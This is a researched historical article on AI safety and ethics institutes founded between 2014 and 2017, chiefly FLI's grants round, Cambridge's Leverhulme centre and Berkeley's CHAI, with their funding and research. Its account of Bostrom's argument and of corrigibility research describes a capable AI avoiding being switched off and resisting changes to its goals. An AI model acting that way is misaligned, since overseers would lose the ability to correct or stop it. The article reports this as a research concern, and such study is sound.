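# Research institutes founded between 2014 and 2017 to study AI's social effects and its compatibility with human interests

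## Why new institutes appeared between 2014 and 2017

Between 2014 and 2017, universities, private donors and technology companies set up a first wave of research bodies to study artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on people. Some, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, worked mainly on keeping future machines under human control. Others, such as the AI Now Institute in New York, studied systems that courts, employers and police forces already used. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge tried to cover both, and DeepMind, an AI company in London, opened its own ethics unit. Before 2014, only a handful of small organisations had worked on such questions full-time, and few AI researchers took much notice of them.

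### What had changed in AI

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs, by a margin that surprised the field. Their program's five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of the pictures, against 26% for the runner-up. They had used deep learning, which passes data through many layers of simple units and adjusts them, example by example, until the right answers come out, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. The same method improved speech recognition and machine translation over the next few years.

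DeepMind, founded in 2010 by Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to favour those that earn a reward. In 2013 the company showed a program that learned seven Atari video games using only the pixels on the screen and the score. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million and promised its founders an ethics board. By 2015 DeepMind had extended the method to 49 games without redesigning the program for each. In March 2016 its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Many specialists had thought such a result was ten years away.

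One worry that followed was that people might lose control of AI. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that a machine's intelligence does not limit its possible goals, so a very capable machine could pursue a foolish or harmful goal with great skill. Nearly any goal would also give it reason to gather resources, avoid being switched off and stop people from changing the goal. If such a machine could improve its own design, it might pass human ability too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake in its instructions. This speed matters because slower progress would let engineers find the faults in weaker systems first. In 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars.

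The other worry was about decisions computers were already making. In May 2016 the newsroom ProPublica published a study of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants had been labeled higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants.

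Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant the same thing for everyone: Black and white defendants with equal scores went on to reoffend at about equal rates. Statisticians soon showed that both sides could be right. Write p for the share of a group who reoffend, V for the share of those with a high-risk label who do so, and M for the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The share of harmless defendants who get the high-risk label is then

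p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − M).

Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people labelled high-risk reoffend, and the label misses 35% of those who reoffend. If half of the first group reoffends, 43% of its members who don't reoffend are wrongly labelled high-risk. If 40% of the second group reoffends, the figure is 29%. Better software cannot make the label equally reliable and the error rates equal for both groups unless it predicts perfectly. Someone has to choose which kind of equality matters, and that gave lawyers and social scientists a role in a subject that engineers had handled.

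These two worries motivated research in two fields. AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, which in this period mostly meant future systems more capable than people. AI ethics is research on AI's moral and social effects, mostly those of systems already in use. People often sorted the same subjects into long-term and near-term concerns, though autonomous weapons and job losses did not fit neatly into either category.

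### The older organisations and their money

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the oldest of the safety organisations in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian charity that worked on mathematical models of highly capable machines. Its outlook has not softened, and by October 2026 its president, Nate Soares, had stopped saving for a pension because he believed advanced AI could cause human extinction within a decade, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026).

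Bostrom himself was based at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which opened in 2005 with an initial term of three years. It studied existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Sandberg (2024) gives an insider's history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and admits that his view is partial. For the first years the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director, and they wrote about less relevant topics to bring in money. The technology author James Martin's school at Oxford supplied £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. The institute had nothing like an endowment, which is a sum invested so that its income funds an institution indefinitely.

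AI was not the Future of Humanity Institute's main subject at first. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference on AI, where Hassabis spoke for the newly founded DeepMind, and it hired two technical safety researchers over the next two years. Fundraising became easier after the book sold well. From 2020, however, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its closing statement, quoted in Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, attributed the closure to "increasing administrative headwinds".

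In November 2012, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, announced a similar institute at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They did not yet have premises or long-term funds. Its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, came from the Oxford institute's administration. The centre studied climate change, disease and war as well as AI. None of these three organisations belonged to a computer science department, which made it easy for AI researchers to doubt that the subject was scientific.

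Much of the new money came through effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Some of them reason that extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, so even a small reduction in its probability is very valuable, particularly where few other donors fund the work. Sceptics object that nobody can estimate such small probabilities, so the calculations can justify almost anything. The grantmaker most influenced by this thinking was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It named risks from AI a priority in March 2015. By then, another organisation had already found a way to involve AI researchers.

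### The Future of Life Institute

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. They launched it at MIT in May 2014 and ran it almost entirely as volunteers. The institute did little research of its own, but it brought people together and then funded some of them.

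The Future of Life Institute held its first large event, paid for by Tallinn, in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), the 79 participants included all three founders of DeepMind, Google's general counsel, several past or present heads of AI's professional societies, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The organisers excluded the press and barred participants from quoting speakers without permission, so researchers could discuss machines that surpass humans without their remarks appearing in the news.

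The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) records the conference programme. One session dealt with jobs and wages, and another with how and when human-level AI might come. Bostrom, Tallinn and the entrepreneur Elon Musk were among the speakers on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction. The last morning covered law and problems such as liability for self-driving cars. If these cars halved the 32,000 yearly deaths on American roads, their makers could expect 16,000 lawsuits and no thanks for the lives saved. No session was about discrimination by automated systems, which helps to explain why the AI ethics institutes had other origins. AI Now, for instance, grew out of a series of White House workshops in 2016.

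The meeting led to a mildly worded open letter, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories praised recent progress, raised the hope of ending disease and poverty, and asked for research to make sure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". They mentioned neither extinction nor superintelligence, probably so that people who thought Bostrom was quite wrong could also sign. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories on 11 January. The total passed 8,600 by the end of the year and later reached 11,251. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known figures in deep learning, signed.

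Musk responded within days by promising $10 million, citing the signatures as his reason. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Most of the money was to go to technical work and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy.

### The grants round of 2015

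The Future of Life Institute invited proposals that winter and received nearly 300, requesting about $105 million in total. Reviewers chose finalists, a panel met in late June, and the institute announced 37 winners on 1 July. Every account gives 37 winners, but they differ on the total awarded. The announcement gave about $7 million, the annual report gave $7.1 million, and the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives $6.5 million. The awards itemised in the annual report add up to $6,704,830, which is the safest figure for what the panel recommended.

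Of that total, $1.5 million went to a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy under Bostrom. Four conferences and training programmes shared about $449,000. The other 32 awards funded research projects, and half of these were for $125,000 or less. The largest project award, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, for work on value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with what people want. One of the smallest, $49,310, went to AI Impacts, a forecasting project. Grace (2015) estimated in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and a smaller Oxford grant would pay one part-time researcher until September 2016.

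The funded projects were more varied than the publicity suggested. Android Authority's *$7 million in grants awarded* (2015) appeared under a headline about stopping an AI from taking over the world, and some projects did address that kind of risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute planned toy models of a "corrigible" agent, one with no incentive to resist when its programmers try to correct its goals. Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, proposed a system that acts as its human operator would have acted, so that people keep some control without having to approve every step. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University wanted learning programs to detect situations unlike those they had learned from, and other winners studied financial markets, autonomous weapons and the future of work. Daniel Weld of the University of Washington cited recent successes with Atari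 games and self-driving cars, and asked how to stop such programs from causing harm as a side effect of pursuing their goals.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes how the round worked. Only $6 million of Musk's gift was available for it, and the institute had to pay this out at $2 million a year for three years. Projects lasting one or two years would have left some of the later money unspent. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which solved this problem and paid for more projects. The institute also told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why few of the winning projects were about deep learning.

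The funders and applicants belonged to a small circle. Open Philanthropy disclosed that its staff had friends, housemates and former colleagues among the applicants and among those running the competition. One of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, sat on the review panel and argued for eleven proposals at the first stage. Ten of them advanced, and four won grants.

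By April 2017 the Future of Life Institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended, though these counts measure only activity. In Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), staff identified four projects as especially likely to help the field grow and nine more that Open Philanthropy might have funded itself. They judged that eight others, from people within effective altruism, would quite likely have gone ahead in some form anyway. They had also grown more worried that some academics had labelled work they already planned to do as safety research. The average project cost about $60,000 a year, less than staff would have expected to pay for one graduate student.

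Grants of that size could not create an institute, but the round and the conference did much to develop the researchers whom larger donors then funded, and to make their work respectable. When Cambridge won £10 million for the Leverhulme centre in December 2015, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) described the centre as building on the "Puerto Rico Agenda". Its director, Price, and the leaders of its branches at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley had all attended the San Juan conference. Russell opened the Berkeley centre in August 2016 and said that the Future of Life Institute had funded the earlier work (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*). Bostrom, Price and Russell were already active, so some of this would have happened without Tegmark's volunteers, but probably later and with fewer computer scientists.

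The institute has become much larger and more openly political. Its second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced a widely cited list of principles for AI. In March 2023 the institute called for a pause in training the largest models, and in 2025 for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants. The cryptocurrency programmer Vitalik Buterin made a very large gift in 2021, part of which serves as an endowment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. The institute now refuses money from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it names Musk's SpaceXAI as one. It still depends on very few donors. According to the institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025, one donor accounted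 for 99% of revenue, and nearly all of that year's income came from a related body, the Lightcone Foundation.

### Which bodies belong to the first wave

The first wave consists of organisations founded or announced between 2014 and 2017 whose main subject is AI's effects or its safety. Several well-known related organisations meet either the date criterion or the subject criterion, but not both.

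| Body | Began | Why it falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2000 | Too early |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | Too early, and its subject was wider than AI |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | Too early, and its subject is wider than AI |
| Data & Society, New York | 2014 | Studies data and digital technology in general |
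| Alan Turing Institute, London | 2015 | Began as Britain's national institute for data science |
| OpenAI, San Francisco | 2015 | Did safety research, but its main business was building AI |

Nearly all the institutes that meet the criteria were founded in the United States or Britain, where most of the interested donors were. Two organisations elsewhere come close to meeting them. AlgorithmWatch started in Berlin in 2016 to investigate automated decisions, though it does campaigning and journalism as much as research. In September 2017 the anthropologist Genevieve Bell launched the 3A Institute at the Australian National University in Canberra to create a new branch of engineering for managing AI systems safely. Japan's RIKEN research organisation opened a large AI centre in 2016 with a group on AI in society, but the centre worked mainly on machine learning itself.

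## The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge studies the nature of intelligence and the ethics and effects of AI. It opened in October 2016 with a ten-year, £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that the soap manufacturer William Lever established in his will. The centre therefore did not initially depend on funding from technology companies or effective altruism donors.

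### How Cambridge won the grant

The Leverhulme Trust announced a competition for new research centres on 10 December 2014, about three weeks before the San Juan conference. Its *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015) set out the terms. Each winner could receive up to £10 million over ten years to study an emerging topic of importance to society, and each British university could lead only one bid. The trust wanted original research that combined several disciplines, and accepted that such work might be riskier than usual.

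Each university could submit only one bid, so much of the competition took place inside the universities. In Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a research manager describes how one university chose its bid. Academics had six weeks to write a three-page outline. Ten groups submitted one, and a panel from several faculties picked the winner. The trust also required that no equivalent centre exist anywhere in the world. The manager phoned the trust to ask what "disruptive thinking" meant, and its staff were surprised that anyone needed an explanation.

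The demand for novelty was awkward for Cambridge, which already had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute, which the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) called the largest institute in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh developed Cambridge's bid at the existential risk centre, together with the university's humanities research centre, and the Future of Humanity Institute joined as a partner. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) made clear that the new centre would be separate. Its broad remit probably also helped, since neither of the older institutes covered AI's social effects in general.

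Cambridge won one of four awards in December 2015. The other three went to Dundee for forensic science, Liverpool for designing new materials and Sheffield for work on limiting climate change. The Leverhulme Trust (2016) described Cambridge's task as developing a new field of research on the long-term impacts of AI.

### Ten years of money for four universities

The grant was worth up to £1 million a year, about five times what the Future of Humanity Institute had received from James Martin's school in its early years. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected it to fund about ten postdoctoral posts across the partner universities. Up to about £100,000 a year would be available for each post, enough to pay a researcher with some left for students, workshops and administration.

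The length of the grant mattered as much as its size. A researcher on a two-year project has to start looking for the next job after about a year, and few young philosophers or computer scientists would specialise in a subject whose funding might disappear. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought one of the most important results would be letting talented people expect lasting careers in the field, and hoped to raise longer-term money on top of the grant. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher of mind, had such a career. According to the curriculum vitae in Shevlin (2026), he joined the centre as a researcher in May 2017, became a senior researcher in 2021 and has been associate director for education since 2023.

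Such a grant also costs the host university money, because the trust pays for little of the professors' time. In its *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026), written for staff planning a bid in a later round, the University of Glasgow expects the trust to cover at most a third of a leader's time for three years. That is one year's work out of ten, and the university has to cover the rest. Later grants may also run for less than a decade. C2D3's *Restricted Call*, a Cambridge notice about a later round, gives a term of five to ten years.

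Price directed the centre, and Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who worked on machine learning, was his deputy. The three partner universities, known as spokes, were each to host some of the researchers. Bostrom led the work at Oxford, and Murray Shanahan, who studied cognition and robotics, led it at Imperial College London. Russell led it at Berkeley, where the Center for Human-Compatible AI had opened two months before the Cambridge centre. In July 2016 Cambridge appointed Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former British diplomat, to run the centre day to day, according to the University of Cambridge's *Award winning writer will oversee Artificial Intelligence research collaboration* (2016).

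The founding announcements gave no figure for any university's share of the £10 million, though Bostrom said the money would let his Oxford institute expand its research significantly. Oxford is no longer listed as a spoke, and the University of Cambridge's donor appeal, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, now lists only Imperial and Berkeley. The most likely reason is that Bostrom's institute closed in April 2024.

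### A remit wider than catastrophic risk

In the founding statement, Ó hÉigeartaigh made the safe and beneficial long-term development of AI the main focus and promised a broader remit than that of the existential risk centre, whose AI work concentrated on catastrophe and superintelligence. In the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh described placing those concerns "in a broader context" and gave autonomous weapons and different kinds of intelligence as examples.

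The announcement's scope was broad by the standards of the existential risk centre, but it left out much of what worried AI's critics in 2015. It did not mention biased decisions by courts or employers, and its only specific example of a near-term concern was weapons that choose their own targets.

The centre opened with at least six projects, which Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* listed by title:

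| Project | Kind of question |
|---|---|
| The value alignment problem | How can a machine's goals be made to fit what people want? |
| Kinds of intelligence | How do the abilities of animals, people and machines differ? |
| Autonomous weapons: prospects for regulation | Could states agree on limits, and could anyone enforce them? |
| Policy and responsible innovation | What should governments and developers do as AI improves? |
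| AI: agents and persons | When, if ever, does a machine act for itself or deserve moral concern? |
| Science, value and the future of intelligence | How do people's values shape what scientists count as intelligence? |

Of the six, only value alignment was mainly a technical problem, and philosophers could contribute to all of them. This suited a centre led by a philosopher and made it different in character from Russell's group of computer scientists at Berkeley.

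The centre had ten projects by the time Price described it to other philosophers of science in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. The additions included projects on AI's effects on democracy, the stories people tell about intelligent machines, and ways to make learning systems fair and their decisions understandable. Each project had an academic leader, and most employed at least one postdoctoral researcher. Price called the projects the "root structure" of a new community because most brought in people from other universities or outside partners.

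The centre has since shifted its focus further toward present harms. Its current appeal to donors still includes consciousness and the nature of intelligence, but also feminist AI, injustice that AI makes worse, and the natural environment. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that researchers on near-term and long-term concerns should work together, and the centre's programme became an attempt to bring the two groups together.

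### Testing machines as psychologists test animals

The project on kinds of intelligence produced the centre's best-known experiment. In 2019, most tests of AI measured how well a program did at a task it had practised, such as a particular video game. A high score could come from general ability or from millions of rounds of practice, and researchers could not tell which from the score alone. Psychologists who study animals have a similar difficulty. A crow that finds hidden food may understand that objects continue to exist when out of sight, or it may have learned that a certain gesture by the experimenter means food. Psychologists distinguish between these explanations by testing the animal on variations of the task that it has never met.

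Matthew Crosby of Imperial, Marta Halina of Cambridge and their colleagues turned this approach into a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. They built a simulated arena containing food, walls, ramps, tunnels, transparent barriers and areas that harmed any program that entered them. Competitors could train a program in the arena however they liked, but did not see the 300 tests beforehand. The tests fell into ten groups, from reaching food to reasoning about cause and effect. In one kind of test, food rolled out of sight behind a barrier, and the program had to go behind the barrier to find it.

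The best entries could usually find food in plain view and get around simple obstacles, but they did poorly when they had to remember or infer where the food was. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues later gave some of the tests to 52 children aged six to ten and published the results in 2022 as *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*. The children and 30 of the programs did about equally well at basic navigation, and both did badly at using tools. The children did much better at taking detours, working out by elimination where food must be, and keeping track of hidden objects.

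The comparison was not entirely fair to the programs, because the children had years of experience with real objects and the programs had learned only from the simulation. The main finding still holds, since the purpose was to discover which abilities the programs had acquired, whatever the reason. In 2024 another group from the centre connected that year's leading language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to the arena. They could complete some tests without special training, but the children still did better. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

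A larger study from 2025, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, applied the same idea to language models. Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues at the centre, Microsoft and elsewhere wrote 18 scales for the demands that a question can make, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it needs. They had a language model rate about 16,000 existing test questions on each scale, starting from 0 for no demand at all. Then they tried the questions on 15 language models and looked at how success declined as the demand rose. In simplified form, the chance of a right answer follows the curve

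P = 1/(1 + e^(−k(a − d))),

where d is the level of demand, k sets how steeply performance falls, and a is the model's ability. When the demand equals the ability, the model succeeds half the time. If k is 1.5, a model with an ability of 3 should answer 82% of the questions at level 2 and 18% of those at level 4.

An ordinary test score is an average over the questions in the test, so it cannot be used to predict how a model will do on a different task. Rating each question on a set of scales makes such predictions possible. A separate program given only a question's ratings predicted with about 88% accuracy whether models such as GPT-4o would answer it correctly. The researchers also found that some well-known tests did not measure what their makers intended. For example, a test of logical reasoning based on civil service examinations also required considerable specialist knowledge. The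 method depends on the language model rating the questions sensibly, and someone has to extend the scales as models master the hardest levels.

### Stories about AI and a map of its ethics

Cave and Kanta Dihal, a scholar of literature and science at the centre, led the work on AI narratives with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Their workshops for scientists, writers and scholars led to a 2018 report, *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter*. It argued that English-language stories tend to show AI in human form and to present either extreme hopes or extreme fears about it. Such stories can mislead the public about what AI does, and they draw attention to robot rebellions and away from less dramatic problems.

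In a 2019 paper, Cave and Dihal examined about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted their visions of AI into four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their humanity. They want freedom from work, but worry about becoming useless. Machines that satisfy every desire might leave people with no need for one another, and machines that give their owners power over others might turn against the owners.

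Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan then asked a representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain about these eight visions. Only two, longer life and an easier life, produced more excitement than concern. Many respondents also felt unable to influence how AI developed, often because they thought companies or governments would decide. The survey can't establish that stories caused the concern, since people might fear obsolescence without having read about it in fiction.

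The centre's most useful contribution to policy was probably a report for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds social research. Jess Whittlestone, Rune Nyrup, Anna Alexandrova, Dihal and Cave published *Ethical and Societal Implications of Algorithms, Data, and Artificial Intelligence* in 2019. Companies and governments were then issuing long lists of principles for AI, nearly all of which included fairness, privacy and human control. Whittlestone and colleagues reviewed research across several disciplines and concluded that these lists gave little help with actual decisions, because people used the same words for different things and the principles conflicted when applied.

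They proposed that researchers study the conflicts directly, and began with four:

- More accurate predictions can come at the expense of fair and equal treatment.
- Services tailored to each person can weaken solidarity between citizens.
- Using personal data to improve public services can intrude on privacy.
- Automation can make life more convenient while taking away activities that give people skill and dignity.

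The dispute over the COMPAS score is close to the first of these. How to respond depends on why the values conflict. Sometimes no action can satisfy both, and someone has to choose. In other cases the obstacle is practical. A hospital might have to pool its patients' records to train a diagnostic program today, but better methods could make sharing them unnecessary. Some supposed conflicts disappear once someone finds a third option. Whittlestone and colleagues wanted more evidence about what the technology could do and what different groups of people thought of it. They offered no rule for ranking the values, which makes the report less useful to an official who has to decide this week, but any such rule would have been as contestable as the principles it replaced.

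As part of the centre's research on gender, Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth studied software that companies claimed could judge a job applicant's personality from a video interview while ignoring race and gender. In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (2022), they argued that software cannot separate race and gender from the rest of a person, because both affect how people speak and how others see them. They also worked with a group of Cambridge students to build a simple imitation of such software. Its personality scores changed when the same person altered their expression or clothing, or when the lighting was different. They did not test a commercial product with this demonstration, but it gave employers a good reason to demand evidence from the sellers.

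### Recent work on agents and machine minds

The centre has continued to publish on both present systems and more speculative questions. In February 2026 Leon Staufer, a researcher there, and colleagues at several other universities released *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers 30 prominent AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as browsing the web or writing software with little supervision. They gathered what the developers had published about each agent and asked the companies for corrections. Only four of the agents had a published safety document about the agent itself, and 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. Some companies may have run tests without releasing the results, so the figures measure openness more than safety, but they still matter to outsiders, who have little other information about the agents' safety.

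Shevlin's recent papers deal with machine minds and AI that imitates people, subjects that have become less hypothetical since 2016. According to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*, Shevlin reported in spring 2026 that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude had sent an unprompted email about one of these papers, which it said dealt with questions it actually faced. The email is poor evidence of consciousness, because language models learn from a great deal of human writing and easily produce such sentences. But it suggests why people might start to believe in machine consciousness before anyone has settled whether it exists.

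### The centre after its first grant

Teaching has given the centre a more permanent place in the university, because students pay fees and lecturers who run a degree are harder to cut than researchers on a grant. The centre started a part-time master's course in AI ethics and society in 2021 and later added a full-time one in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. ITV's *University of Cambridge launches AI research centre to ensure technology benefits humanity* (2023) described Cambridge's master's degree in the subject as the first in Britain. Shevlin has overseen more than 100 graduate students, and the Institute for Technology and Humanity lists an associate professor and a university assistant professor among the centre's staff.

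The Institute for Technology and Humanity is now the centre's parent body. Cambridge launched it in November 2023 to bring together the Leverhulme centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which develops AI as well as studying it. According to the institute's *About* page, sharing a site should help the three to work together. Cave became its first director (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge*, 2023). The arrangement reunited the Leverhulme centre with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which had written its founding proposal, though each kept its name.

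The centre's leadership has also changed. Price retired from the Cambridge chair in 2020. By July 2026 Rachel Adams had become executive director, while Cave remained academic director and co-directed the Institute for Technology and Humanity, according to the institute's *Dr Rachel Adams*. Adams founded the Global Center on AI Governance and wrote *The New Empire of AI*, a book about AI and inequality between countries. She also co-led the drafting of the African Union's AI strategy, according to Globethics' *Rachel Adams*. Her appointment fits the centre's move toward questions of justice and brings in experience of countries that the first wave of institutes mostly ignored.

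Counted from the opening, the ten years of Leverhulme funding ended in October 2026. Cambridge has not publicly named a replacement of similar size, and its appeal now invites philanthropists and companies to become partners. Other funders have paid for specific projects and posts. The German foundation Stiftung Mercator has supported a joint programme with the University of Bonn on desirable forms of digital technology since 2022, and a donor, Christina Gaw, funded the posts in gender and technology. DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, paid for work on measuring AI's abilities. At the end of 2026, the university and its students most likely support the teaching staff, while most of the research depends on separate grants. This would make the centre secure as a department but less free to choose its subjects than in 2016.

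The centre also has close personal links with Google. Shevlin's curriculum vitae lists a job at Google DeepMind from May 2026, with the title "Philosopher", working on machine minds, relationships between people and AI, and human flourishing. Varsity reports that Shevlin will continue to teach and do research at Cambridge part-time. The curriculum vitae also lists a personal gift of $50,000 from Google in 2022 for research on language models and empathy. Two of the centre's original leaders had made similar moves. Shanahan joined DeepMind in 2017 while keeping a post at Imperial, and Ghahramani went to Uber and then to Google.

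These moves have advantages, because a philosopher inside DeepMind can see unreleased systems and may influence how the company designs them, which a journal article is unlikely to do. But Shevlin remains the centre's associate director for education, so a company employee helps lead the training of people who may later have to judge that company. Nothing in the public record suggests that Google has interfered with the centre's teaching or research. The risk is influence that is harder to detect, such as a scholar choosing less critical questions, and it grows if the centre replaces the Leverhulme money with gifts from AI companies.

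## The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, works on keeping people in control of AI systems, including future ones that may be more capable than people. Stuart Russell founded it in August 2016. He thought engineers had been defining AI in a way that becomes dangerous as machines improve, and much of the centre's best-known research develops an alternative. CHAI therefore had a narrower starting point than the Leverhulme centre at Cambridge, which began with a wide range of questions.

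### The founding grant and its successors

Open Philanthropy funded the launch, recommending $5,555,550 over five years. Its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* explains the decision mainly as an attempt to build a research field. Staff expected a centre to help researchers learn about AI safety and perhaps choose it as a career, and to give those already committed more time to work on it. They also hoped that a well-funded group at a major university would establish AI safety as part of machine learning.

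Open Philanthropy was drawn to the center in large part because of Russell. Its staff knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks that worried them, and they thought he communicated well and had a good reputation throughout the field. Seven other professors joined as investigators or collaborators: Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, and two each at Cornell and the University of Michigan.

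Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, enough to cover more than half of the first year's spending but only about a sixth of the later annual spending. Russell also had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, so Berkeley's share of the £10 million Leverhulme grant was probably a little over a tenth. Most of this money already had a use, and Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantially more. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million, but competition was fierce and Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result.

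Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast to check its judgement later. It gave a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. The reputation condition was probably met, since Open Philanthropy later increased its support. The spending condition is more doubtful. The centre would have needed nearly as much money from other sources as from Open Philanthropy, and it hired its first research scientist, Andrew Critch, only in March 2018, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*.

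*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, a record kept by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, dates the grant's renewal to January 2021. The new grant was for five years and about twice the size of the old one. Open Philanthropy also supported the centre through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that hires staff and buys equipment for university researchers. Professors and students had said that the centre could make more progress with more engineers, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers*. Open Philanthropy's grant for interns began at $500,000 and had more than doubled by May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*.

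| Award date | Amount | Recipient | Purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 | Berkeley | Launch | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2019 | $250,000 | The initiative | Machine learning engineers | Good Ventures |
| November 2019 | $200,000 | Berkeley | Students and postdoctoral researchers | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2019 | $705,000 | The initiative | Researchers and general support | Open Philanthropy |
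| January 2021 | $11,955,246 (revised in 2024) | Berkeley | Renewal | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2022 | $1,126,160 | The initiative | Computing cluster and its upkeep | Open Philanthropy |
| After February 2022 | $1,050,000 (revised in 2025) | The initiative | Interns | Longterm Wiki |

These grants total about $20.8 million, not counting an earlier one to the initiative in July 2017. Other donors gave far less. By June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given nearly $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds over $120,000, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*.

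### Russell's case against fixed objectives

In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, a person gives a machine a fixed objective, such as winning at chess or getting to the airport, and the machine works out how to achieve it. This works well in a laboratory, where a robot can do little and its designers can foresee most of the results. It becomes less safe as machines gain more ways to act, because people rarely manage to write down everything they care about. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then could not eat.

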